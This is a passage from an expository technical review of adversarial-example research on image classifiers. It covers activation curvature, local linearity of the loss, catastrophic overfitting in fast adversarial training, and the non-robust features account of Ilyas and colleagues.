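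The new network remained accurate under both iterative attacks, but one reason to doubt this result is that the version of PGD used was too weak to measure robustness reliably. PGD should be at least as damaging as iterated FGSM, yet it left the ReLU network with 67.4% accuracy, compared with 0.06% under iterated FGSM. De Alfaro suggested that this version of PGD mainly changed the pixels with the largest gradients, whereas iterated FGSM changes every pixel by the full amount.

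The other reason is that the network's true gradients carry little information. Far from its stored point, an RBF unit is almost flat, like a saturated sigmoid. Training with the true gradients reached only about 86% accuracy. De Alfaro raised this to about 97% by replacing them with artificial gradients that fade more slowly. An attacker who follows the true gradients faces the same difficulty. De Alfaro acknowledged that gradients near valid digits are little help in finding adversarial examples, but did not test examples transferred from other networks. The 93% could therefore be real or another case of gradient masking.

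Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, kept ordinary ReLU layers and replaced only the final weighted sums with one RBF unit per digit. Each unit measures how far the image's features lie from its class. If even the nearest class is too far away, the network rejects the image. An attack counts as successful only if the network gives a wrong digit instead of rejecting the image.

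This made attacks harder but did not stop them. Habib Zadeh and colleagues attacked 100 MNIST digits, trying to get each one classified as each of the nine other digits. With the rejection threshold set so that the network still classified 98% of ordinary test digits correctly, an iterative sign attack reached an average of 3.9 of the nine targets. Against an ordinary network it reached only 1.0, but with much smaller changes, averaging 0.05 per pixel instead of 0.175. The stronger L-BFGS attack needed an average distortion of 0.072 for the RBF version and 0.049 for the ordinary one, or ℓ2 lengths of about 2.0 and 1.4. Adding noise during training and rejecting more images helped further, but L-BFGS still often succeeded. All the earlier layers kept their ReLUs, so the experiment mainly tests the option to reject rather than the effect of the network's linearity.

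None of these experiments shows that an accurate, strongly nonlinear network resists a strong direct attack. They also used only MNIST, where large budgets and simple images make robustness easier to achieve.

### Smooth activations in adversarial training

In 2020 Cihang Xie and colleagues tested whether the sharp corner of the ReLU interferes with adversarial training, since the gradient can change abruptly there while the training procedure searches for an adversarial example. They replaced the ReLU with smooth approximations to help training find harder examples and make better updates to the weights. When training used a one-step attack, the change raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 33.0% to 42.3% and slightly improved its accuracy on unaltered images.

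Later work found a less consistent benefit. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) compared activation functions by their curvature, defined as the largest value of the second derivative, which measures how fast a function's slope changes. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a stronger attack, ten-step PGD, and tested it with 20-step PGD at 8/255. The curvatures in the table follow from the activation formulas.

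| Activation | Curvature | Robust accuracy, training images | Test images, end of training | Test images, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 2.0 | 92.27% | 47.21% | 50.31% |
| ReLU | Infinite at zero | 82.46% | 49.25% | 51.06% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 65.45% | 49.31% | 50.15% |
| Mish | 0.64 | 57.00% | 49.18% | 49.62% |
| SiLU | 0.50 | 56.15% | 48.91% | 49.41% |

Low curvature reduced the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images from 45 points for LiSHT to 7 for SiLU, mainly because the networks did worse on training images. Robust accuracy on test images hardly changed, and the ReLU did best if training stopped at the right time. On CIFAR-100, SiLU ended training with 24.29% robust accuracy and the ReLU with 18.81%, but their best checkpoints were almost equal (25.82% and 25.91%). Low curvature therefore mostly prevented the loss of robust accuracy that often occurs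 late in adversarial training.

Smoothness was not necessary for this effect. Singla and colleagues also tried the leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope below zero, where the ReLU is flat. It still has a corner, but raising the lower slope makes the corner less sharp and the function closer to linear. Once the corner was shallow enough, the late loss of robustness disappeared as well.

They explain the effect through the curvature of the network's output as a function of its input. Suppose an attacker has to raise the output by 1 and the gradient has length 1. If the output is linear, the attacker needs a change of length 1. If the second derivative along the gradient is 4, a change of length t raises the output by t + 2t², so a change of length 0.5 is enough. More curvature can therefore help an attacker when the initial gradient is the same. In their trained networks, activations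 with higher curvature produced higher curvature over inputs, but the small differences in the best test results suggest that other influences largely cancelled the effect.

### A family of activations with adjustable curvature

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied curvature over a much wider range. Their activation functions have a setting α that controls how sharply the function bends at zero, and come in three forms:

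| Form | Formula | Second derivative at zero |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | ln(1 + exp(αx))/α | α/4 |
| β = 1 | x/(1 + exp(−αx)) | α/2 |
| β = 2 | x times the derivative of the β = 1 form | α |

The second derivative of each form is largest at zero. The β = 0 form is a scaled softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, and the β = 1 form with α = 1 is the SiLU, also called Swish.

They adversarially trained ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a budget of 8/255. The training methods were TRADES, DAJAT (which adds stronger data augmentation), and DKL (which changes the loss function). They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at the same budget. One of AutoAttack's four attacks needs no gradients, so gradient masking is a less likely explanation than in the MNIST experiments.

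In the most detailed experiment, they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with DAJAT, using all three forms and values of α from 1 to 50. The three forms gave clearly different curves when they plotted robust accuracy against α, but the curves nearly coincided when they plotted it against the maximum second derivative, up to a value of about 15. Robust accuracy rose until the maximum second derivative reached about 4, peaked between 4 and 10, and then declined, most steeply for β = 2. They found the same peak with the other training methods, with WideResNet-28-10 and on CIFAR-100, but they did not test every combination. For example, the WideResNet results are only for TRADES on CIFAR-10.

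The next table compares their functions, tuned to a second derivative of 7, with common activation functions. All results are for ResNet-18 trained with DAJAT on CIFAR-10.

| Activation | Maximum second derivative | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Infinite at zero | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| Swish | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
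| Tuned, β = 0 | 7 | 86.65% | 54.57% |
| Tuned, β = 1 | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |
| Tuned, β = 2 | 7 | 86.08% | 54.49% |

The best tuned function beat the ReLU by 3.4 points. Yu and colleagues trained each setting only once because adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The peak is more credible than any single result because three forms and many neighbouring settings gave a similar curve. But the second derivative cannot be the only thing that matters, since GELU and ELU have similar maximum second derivatives and their robust accuracies differ by 8.6 points.

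The tuned functions are also very close to a ReLU, and the best one in the 2026 experiments is roughly a ReLU with a slightly rounded corner. With a second derivative of 7, the β = 0 form has α = 28. Its value at x = 0.1 is 0.102, where a ReLU gives 0.1, and nearly all of its bend lies between x = −0.1 and x = 0.1. *RCR-AF* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had earlier proposed the same softplus formula with an added clipping step, and noted that its curve was nearly indistinguishable from a ReLU when plotted with α = 20.

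### Curvature over weights

Yu and colleagues attribute the peak to the curvature of the loss over weights, which measures how fast the loss gradient changes when the weights change and the image stays the same. Earlier work had linked minima with low curvature, called "flat" minima, to better performance on new data.

A network with one input x and one hidden unit shows how this differs from curvature over inputs. Let the output be f = vσ(wx), where w and v are weights and σ is now any activation function. Differentiating twice gives

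- vσ″(wx)x² when w varies, and
- vσ″(wx)w² when x varies.

The curvature over the weight and the curvature over the input both contain the activation's second derivative, σ″, but multiply it by different quantities. With an input x = 1 and a weight w = 0.05, the curvature over the weight is 400 times the curvature over the input. A flat minimum therefore does not guarantee that the function is nearly linear around an image.

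For a squared loss with target y, the second derivative of the loss with respect to w is (∂f/∂w)² + (f − y)vσ″(wx)x². Because σ″ is multiplied by the network's error, f − y, increasing it has more effect when the error is large, as it often is in adversarial training. Yu and colleagues derived the corresponding formula for deep networks, which sums over all the paths from the weight to the output. They also measured the average size of the loss's second derivatives in ResNet-18. It was lowest when the activation's second derivative was between 4 and 10, the range that also gave the best robustness.

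However, these measurements come from networks with ordinary training, not from the adversarially trained networks whose robustness they were meant to explain. The match between the two ranges is suggestive, but it doesn't show that flatter minima caused the higher robust accuracy.

### What a peak in the middle means

The linear and nonlinearity accounts each predict a one-way effect. If the activation's second derivative measured the relevant nonlinearity, a peak would contradict both.

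The maximum second derivative is a poor measure of an activation function's nonlinearity. A ReLU has an infinite second derivative at its corner but is exactly linear on either side, while a gently curved function with a second derivative of 0.5 may be nonlinear over a much wider range. Raising α in the softplus makes the bend sharper but also narrower. Whether this makes the network less linear over the range of changes an attacker can make depends on how many units have inputs close enough to zero for a small change to the image to move them into or across the bend.

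A network can also partly undo the choice of α during training. If the weights into a softplus unit become ten times larger and those out of it ten times smaller, the unit behaves exactly as if α were ten times larger. The best range for α, 4 to 10, therefore depends on the usual size of the weights as well as on the activation function.

The lower robust accuracy on each side of the peak can be explained without either account. In Yu and colleagues' ordinarily trained networks, reducing the second derivative below 4 also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, so the low robust accuracy on that side may partly reflect a weaker classifier. On the other side, a sharp bend in the activation function may make adversarial training harder.

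Adversarial training also limits what the comparison can show about ordinary networks. An ordinarily trained ReLU network classifies almost no CIFAR-10 images correctly under a strong attack at 8/255, whereas the networks in the 2026 comparison classified at least 43% correctly with every activation function. Most of that robustness came from the training method, which adjusts the weights to resist attack. The activation function affected how well the method worked, but one that helps adversarial training does not necessarily remove what makes an ordinary network vulnerable.

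## How linear trained networks are near their inputs

Replacing pooling layers or activation functions changes several properties of a network at once. Researchers can instead leave a trained network unmodified and measure how its loss and class scores change as the input image changes. Over the distances attackers use, ordinary networks are far from exactly linear. Robust networks are closer to linear than vulnerable ones, the opposite of what we would expect if networks were vulnerable because they were "too linear".

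### Slope and curvature

If r is a small change to an image x, the loss after the change is approximately

J(x + r) ≈ J(x) + r·∇J(x) + ½ rᵀHr.

The slope term, r·∇J(x), is the linear estimate of the change in loss that FGSM relies on. The curvature term, ½ rᵀHr, corrects this estimate for changes in the gradient between x and x + r. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of pixels.

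Moving the input a distance t in one direction raises the loss by gt + ½ht², where g and h are the slope and curvature of the loss in that direction. Suppose the network's answer changes once the loss has risen by 1, and the attacker can move the input by at most 0.2.

| Loss function | Slope | Curvature | Rise at t = 0.2 | Distance needed for a rise of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep and straight | 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.10 |
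| Shallow and curved | 1 | 50 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| Shallow and straight | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.00 |

The steep straight function and the shallow curved one both fail within the budget, but the shallow straight one does not. The two straight functions are equally linear, so steepness explains the steep one's failure better than linearity does.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, turned this approximation into bounds for many dimensions. Let g now be the length of the gradient, ν the largest curvature in any direction, and c the rise in loss that the attacker needs. The shortest successful change then has an ℓ2 length of at least

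(g/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1).

With g = 1, ν = 50 and c = 1, this gives 0.18, as in the table. Their upper bound has the same form but uses only the part of the gradient along the direction of greatest curvature. Both bounds shrink as the slope or the curvature grows.

The gradient and the direction of greatest curvature are partly aligned in practice. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the average cosine between them was 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore also benefits from much of the curvature.

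A ReLU network's class scores are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, however often the slope changes from piece to piece. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore measured curvature by comparing gradients at points a small but finite distance apart, which detects these changes in slope.

### Counting the linear pieces

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives a method for finding every linear piece of a network along the straight line between two images. The method follows the line through the network one layer at a time. Convolutions and other weighted sums add no bends. A ReLU layer adds a bend wherever a unit's input crosses zero, and a max-pooling layer adds one wherever a different entry becomes the largest in its window. The method then follows each segment between bends through the next layer separately.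 The number of segments could multiply with every layer, but most ReLUs never switch along the line. The calculation often takes only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units.

They used the method to test what they called the fundamental assumption of the linear account, that an image and its adversarial example lie on the same linear piece. They counted the pieces on the line from an image to an FGSM example that the network classified differently, and then on a line of the same size in a random direction. The table gives the median ratio of the first count to the second, for ordinary training and two kinds of robust training. DiffAI trains a network on computed bounds for the worst case within the budget.

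| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.36 | 1.78 |
| PGD | 1.22 | 1.84 |
| DiffAI | 0.98 | 1.67 |

The FGSM lines crossed many pieces, and in ordinarily trained networks they typically crossed more than the random lines did. Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledged that the linear account does not need the whole line to lie on one piece, because neighbouring pieces could have almost the same slope. So they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient on every piece along the FGSM line, giving longer pieces more weight. The gradients differed by more than 250% on average. They concluded that they had falsified the assumption behind the linear account.

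### Whether this refutes the linear account

These results show that the networks are not exactly linear between an image and its adversarial example. But an attack can still work as long as the slope in the direction of the perturbation stays large enough, and neither the number of linear pieces nor the change in the full gradient measures that slope.

Even if the linear account is right, we should expect more linear pieces in the FGSM direction than in a random direction. An aligned change moves the inputs of hidden units further than a random change of the same size, so it pushes more of them past zero. The number of pieces also doesn't show how much the slope changes between them. In a wide network, each ReLU that switches may change the slope only slightly.

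The 250% figure includes changes in the gradient that have no effect on the attack. Suppose an image has two pixels, and FGSM raises both by the same amount. The gradient is (1, 1) at the image and (3.5, −1.5) on a later piece. The difference, (2.5, −2.5), is 2.5 times as long as the original gradient. But the slope along the attack is the sum of the gradient's two entries, which is 2 on both pieces, so the linear forecast of the loss is exactly right. With thousands of pixels, the gradient can change in many more directions without affecting the attack.

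The slope along the attack is unlikely to stay constant in real networks. In this experiment, though, it must have persisted far enough for the attack to succeed, because every FGSM example had changed the network's classification. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore refuted a strong version of the linear account, in which the network is one linear function across the whole attack. They did not test the weaker version, in which only the slope along the attack has to persist.

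Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, came closer to testing it by focusing on the distances at which the nearest adversarial examples lie. For several images, they plotted a network's class scores along the path to an adversarial example, alongside the scores predicted by a linear approximation at the original image. The two looked very similar, though the network's scores looked less linear on images that were especially hard to attack.

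Their attack also uses the linear forecast to decide which wrong class to aim for. For each wrong class, it divides the gap between that class's score and the current class's score by the length of the difference between their gradients. In a linear classifier, this is exactly the ℓ2 distance to the boundary. If one wrong class trails by 4 points and the gradient difference has length 10, its boundary is 0.4 away. If another trails by 2 points and the gradient difference has length 2, its boundary is 1 away, so the lower-scoring class is the better target.

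On a robust ImageNet classifier, accuracy was 59.84% after an attack on the nine classes that this rule ranked highest, and 59.94% after the same attack on the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. The linear forecast is therefore useful, but it improved the attack by only 0.1 percentage points. Melamed and colleagues tested only robust models, which appear closer to linear than ordinary ones in other measurements.

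For ordinary networks, comparing one-step with iterative attacks gives a rough idea of how much an attacker can achieve using only the slope at the original input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a budget of 4/255, before and after fine-tuning it on adversarial examples. The table gives its accuracy.

| Network | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
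| Ordinary training | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 classifies about 95% of unaltered images correctly. A single FGSM step fools it on more than half of those images, so for them the gradient at the original image is enough to find an adversarial example. But iterative PGD also fools it on nearly all of the 38% that FGSM misses. On these images the gradient changes too much for one full step to work, although a shorter single step might fool some of them.

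### Why robust networks have straighter losses

After fine-tuning, a twenty-step attack lowered accuracy by only about four percentage points more than a single-step attack did. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note the paradox that the network became more robust while simple attacks became almost as effective against it as complex ones. This is what one would expect if the loss had become nearly linear within the perturbation budget.

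They checked this by measuring the curvature of the loss with respect to the input at 100 test images. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the curvature on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They presented this as a reply to Goodfellow and colleagues, arguing that a linear loss near the data helps robustness rather than harms it.

In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) measured γ, the largest gap between the actual loss and its linear approximation over all permitted changes to the input. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, varying the number of PGD steps used to make the training examples. γ was around 10 with one or two steps and around 0.1 with four or more.

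It follows from the definition that, for any permitted change δ,

|J(x + δ) − J(x)| ≤ |δ·∇J(x)| + γ.

A small γ is not enough by itself to make this bound small, since the steep straight function in the first table has a γ of zero. But the usual classification loss can never be negative, and this limits how steep a straight loss can be. If δ raises the loss, the opposite change, −δ, should lower it by about as much. The loss at x − δ is at most J(x) − δ·∇J(x) + γ, and it cannot be below zero. The slope term δ·∇J(x) is therefore at most J(x) + γ, so the loss after an attack is at most

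2J(x) + 2γ.

This assumes that −δ doesn't push any pixel beyond black or white. If the loss at the image is 0.1 and γ is 0.1, no permitted change can raise the loss above 0.4. The correct class then keeps a probability of at least 67%, so the network's answer cannot change. In general, a loss that is low at an image and nearly linear in every direction must also have a small slope there. Qin and colleagues likewise showed that, under some approximations, reducing γ and the ordinary loss is enough to reduce the loss under attack.

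Both groups built training methods on these results. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised differences between the gradients at an image and at a nearby point. At 8/255, this raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 under 20-step PGD from 0.0% to 36.3%, while adversarial training reached 43.7%. Qin and colleagues penalised both γ and the slope term. Under their strongest attack, one of their networks reached 52.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 49.8% for an adversarially trained network with the same architecture and activation function.

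These experiments are good evidence that reducing the curvature of the loss helps to make a network robust, and that the lower curvature isn't merely a side effect of adversarial training. But a penalty on curvature can also reduce the slope of the loss, so the experiments don't show how much each contributes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a link between gradient size and vulnerability, which suggests that much of the robustness comes from the smaller slope.

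### Linear scores can have a curved loss

The puzzle also depends on what one measures, because a classifier with perfectly linear scores can have a sharply curved loss. Goodfellow and colleagues considered how a network's units and class scores respond to small input changes, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the loss.

The two-class digit model that illustrated the original argument is completely linear, yet it counts as strongly nonlinear by this measure. Its score is an exact weighted sum of the pixels. An attack lowers the score from 4 to −5.8 and raises the loss from 0.02 to 5.80. But the loss is almost flat where the model is confident, so extrapolating from the loss gradient at the original digit gives a rise to only 0.19. γ is therefore at least 5.6. If training shrank the weights so that the attack lowered the score by 1 instead of 9.8, the loss would stay nearly flat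 over the whole budget because the model would be less steep, although its scores would be exactly as linear as before.

A straighter loss is therefore compatible with the idea that vulnerable networks respond linearly to many small changes. But robust networks also look more linear in measurements that don't involve the loss. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10 typically had 1.48 times as many linear pieces along FGSM lines as a PGD-trained one, and 3.37 times as many as a DiffAI-trained one. The pattern was less consistent on MNIST, where the ordinary network had slightly fewer pieces than the PGD-trained one.

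### The boundary in fifty directions

Decision boundaries also depend only on the scores, and a linear classifier's boundary between two classes is flat. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattens the boundaries of deep networks. They also measured how many directions lead to a nearby boundary, using 100 CIFAR-10 test images that their networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that would cause an error, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on until they had 50 perpendicular directions.

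The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. The table shows the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks on images moved by a fixed ℓ2 length in the first or tenth direction.

| ℓ2 length | Ordinary, first | Ordinary, tenth | Adversarially trained, first | Adversarially trained, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
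| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |

With perturbations of ℓ2 size 0.5, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, the ordinary network failed on every image in each of the first ten directions. The changes needed to fool it were still hard to see in the fiftieth direction.

Errors in 50 separate directions could still be isolated from one another, so Paiton and colleagues also searched for the boundary along 100 random combinations of the directions around each image. In most cases the distance to the boundary varied smoothly between the original directions, though occasionally the boundary was much further away. They concluded that the boundary stays close to an image throughout a large, continuous subspace, which contradicts the idea that adversarial examples are isolated.

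This is stronger evidence against fine pockets than the earlier attack experiments, because it covers many more directions around each image. Random noise still seldom reaches these broad regions. The part of a random change to a CIFAR-10 image that lies within a given set of 50 directions is typically only about 13% as long as the whole change.

The method is limited by the range of valid pixel values. Paiton and colleagues excluded boundary points outside that range, which for the ordinary network left as few as 40% of the sampled directions in some subspaces. MNIST was harder because its pixels are mostly black or white already, and the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the digits. They also showed that the earlier estimate of about 25 dimensions by Tramèr and colleagues relied on directions that were no longer perpendicular once pixel values were clipped to the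 valid range.

The curvature measurements covered 50 of the CIFAR-10 images and used networks with ELU activations, which are smooth enough to have second derivatives. Adversarial training flattened the boundary near adversarial examples and between pairs of test images, and did so more in the directions an attacker would choose than in random ones. At every measured point, the boundary curved one way in some directions and the opposite way in others, so even an ordinary network's boundary near an image is neither flat nor a simple spike pointing at the image.

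### When training against FGSM suddenly fails

Local nonlinearity matters a lot when a network trains against FGSM alone. Training with a one-step attack takes much less computation than training with PGD, and it often works well at first. Then, within a single pass through the training data, the network can lose all its robustness to iterative attacks while getting better at resisting FGSM. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, which is different from the gradual loss of robust accuracy late in adversarial training.

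Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed a ResNet-18 through such a collapse on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradients at an image and at a random point within the budget. It equals 1 if the loss is linear there and is near 0 if the two gradients are almost at right angles.

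| | Before the collapse | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Training on FGSM examples directly lowers the loss only at the point where the FGSM step lands. If the gradient is nearly constant across the perturbation budget, this also lowers the loss throughout the neighbourhood of each image. If the gradient varies, the loss could be 0.1 at the image, rise to 3 halfway along the step and fall back to 0.1 at the end. Training on the end point does not directly lower the peak, so an iterative attack can stop there.

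The collapsed network is highly nonlinear within the perturbation budget, yet PGD fools it on every image. Like the saturated networks, it is evidence against a simple version of the linear account. But the collapse doesn't explain why ordinary networks are vulnerable, because they were never trained against FGSM and a single step fools them on many images.

The collapse can happen even in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become a version of the Laplace filter, which detects edges and amplifies fine noise. When they set that filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71.

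A simplified, one-dimensional Laplace filter has the weights −1, 2 and −1. On three equal pixels of 0.5, its output is 0. If an attacker changes the pixels to 0.47, 0.53 and 0.47, the output becomes 0.12. With a bias of −0.05, the input to the ReLU goes from −0.05 to 0.07, so the unit switches on. In the trained network, most of this filter's ReLUs were off for an unaltered image. Slight random noise switched on nearly half of them, which changed the gradient almost completely. A trained filter and its ReLUs produced this nonlinearity without max-pooling.

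### Preventing the collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that starting FGSM from a random point within the budget helps mainly because it shortens the changes on average, and the linear forecast is more accurate over shorter distances. Earlier work had recommended the random start in the belief that it made the training examples more diverse. With early stopping, ordinary FGSM training reached 36.4% accuracy under PGD, and the random start raised this to 45.6%. Shortening the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255 without a random start gave 45.4%. At a budget of 10/255, training with the random start collapsed too.

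Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty when the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point have different directions. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255, though training took about three times as long. *SORA* (2026) describes a later penalty, ELLE, by Rocamora and colleagues, which needs only three extra evaluations of the loss. ELLE picks two random points within the budget and a third on the line between them, then penalises any difference between the loss at the third point and the value it would have if the loss were linear between the first two. Both penalties make the loss more linear and prevent the collapse, which supports the view that nonlinearity causes it.

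The collapse also requires that training can change the network's features. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compared FGSM with PGD for adapting pretrained networks to new tasks. FGSM training of all the weights was more stable than training from scratch, but it still collapsed at a budget of 16/255. It did not collapse at any budget tested when only a final linear layer was trained. A new linear layer can only reweight existing features, so it cannot learn a new filter like the one in the four-filter network.

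### How the collapse develops

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 100 batches during FGSM training. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack dropped from 0.82 to 0.

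A running average of the weights, which changes more slowly than the weights, kept its robust accuracy at 44% to 46% throughout. Pan then moved in small steps from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole path, but the curvature over inputs changed drastically and the network lost about 70% of its robustness. Because the training loss was nearly flat along this path, training had little tendency to return to the robust weights.

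To prevent the collapse, Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever robustness on a validation set drops. Combined with a modified training loss, this worked in all of Pan's runs. Resetting does not work for plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights eventually collapse too.

Other recent papers describe catastrophic overfitting in different terms. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links its onset to gradients becoming concentrated in fewer input values. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular answer when a trigger pattern appears in its input. On this view, the network learns to recognise the FGSM change as a trigger, which would explain why accuracy on FGSM examples can double just as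 real robustness disappears.

Short iterative attacks can also miss the collapse. In Pan's experiment, robust accuracy measured with a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% just as the ten-step attack was breaking the network. Because of this gradient masking, even agreement between FGSM and a weak version of PGD is not good evidence that a network is robust or locally linear.

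## Experiments on data and learned features

An ordinary network's loss is steep and somewhat curved near real images, but this doesn't explain why training makes the network sensitive to the particular changes an attacker uses. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that this sensitivity comes from patterns in the training images that predict the label well but mean nothing to people, and that an attacker can reverse these patterns with a small change to an image.

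### Useful features that are easy to reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled 1 and −1, a feature is useful if its value times the label is positive on average. It is robust if this average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this test.

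Suppose each image is two numbers. In class 1 they average 1 and 0.1, and in class −1 they average −1 and −0.1. Within each class, the first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second has a standard deviation of 0.05. If both vary independently and follow a bell curve, the most accurate classifier weights each number by its class 1 average divided by its variance. This gives weights of 1 and 40, so the second number has more influence on the classification.

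| Numbers used | Accuracy | Distance from average image to boundary |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 84% | 1 |
| Second only | 98% | 0.1 |
| Both | 99% | 0.12 |

An attacker who can change either number by 0.2 can reverse the second number's average but not the first's, so only the second is non-robust. Relying on the second number makes the classifier more accurate but about eight times easier to fool. The boundary is tilted, as in Tanay and Griffin's account, but here the tilt does not come from overfitting.

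Ilyas and colleagues analyse the general version of this problem. In their model, adversarial training makes the classifier act as if the data varied more in every direction, so it gives less weight to low-variance features such as the second number.

### Training on wrong labels

To test whether real images contain such features, they built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong:

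1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, they picked a target class, either at random or by taking the next class in the list, so that every dog became a "frog".
3. They used 100 steps of PGD, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to push the network towards the target class.
4. They gave the altered image the target class as its label.
5. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

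They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of ImageNet's photographs into nine broad classes. The new networks had these accuracies:

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. In the next-class version, a network that had learned only what people see would label dogs as frogs and score close to zero. The small adversarial changes must therefore have contained information that also helps classify ordinary photographs.

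The same result can occur with a linear classifier. In the two-number example, an attacker can shift the second number by 0.2 towards the other class in every image, and then swap the labels. The best linear classifier for the relabelled data has a weight of −1 on the first number and 40 on the second. The first weight has the wrong sign for the original images, but the classifier still labels 91% of them correctly.

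### Removing the non-robust features

In the other main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to keep only the robust features. For each training image, they recorded the values in an adversarially trained network's last layer before the class scores. They took a different, randomly chosen image, altered it over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same values, and gave it the first image's label. Features that the robust network did not use stayed as they were in the random image, so they no longer predicted the label.

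The researchers then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. The table gives accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images, with attack budgets measured in the ℓ2 norm.

| Training | Unaltered | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
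| Ordinary, robust features kept | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under attack at the smaller budget from about 4% to 48%, and up to 2,500 steps of PGD did not remove the gain. The data therefore affect vulnerability even when the layers and the training method stay the same. But the new network was much less robust than the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network also determined which features the new images kept, so the experiment transfers some of that network's robustness without independently identifying the non-robust features.

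### The published replies

In 2019, the journal *Distill* published a set of replies to Ilyas and colleagues, who discuss several of them in their paper. Gabriel Goh pointed out that an adversarial change can slightly alter robust features too. When the target class is random, a new network could learn from this leakage, and Goh found that it accounts for a small amount of the accuracy. Leakage is less likely to explain the result when the target is always the next class, because the robust features would then mostly lead the network to the wrong answer.

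Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks, and found that a new network cannot learn to classify ordinary images from them. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit quirks of one network rather than useful features. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and claim only that useful non-robust features are enough to cause vulnerability, not that they cause all of it.

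### Transfer without linear models

If two networks learn the same non-robust features, a change that reverses those features can fool both, whether or not either network is linear. To test this explanation of transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images that had been altered to make a ResNet-50 predict the next class, and labeled as that class. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained on ordinary data.

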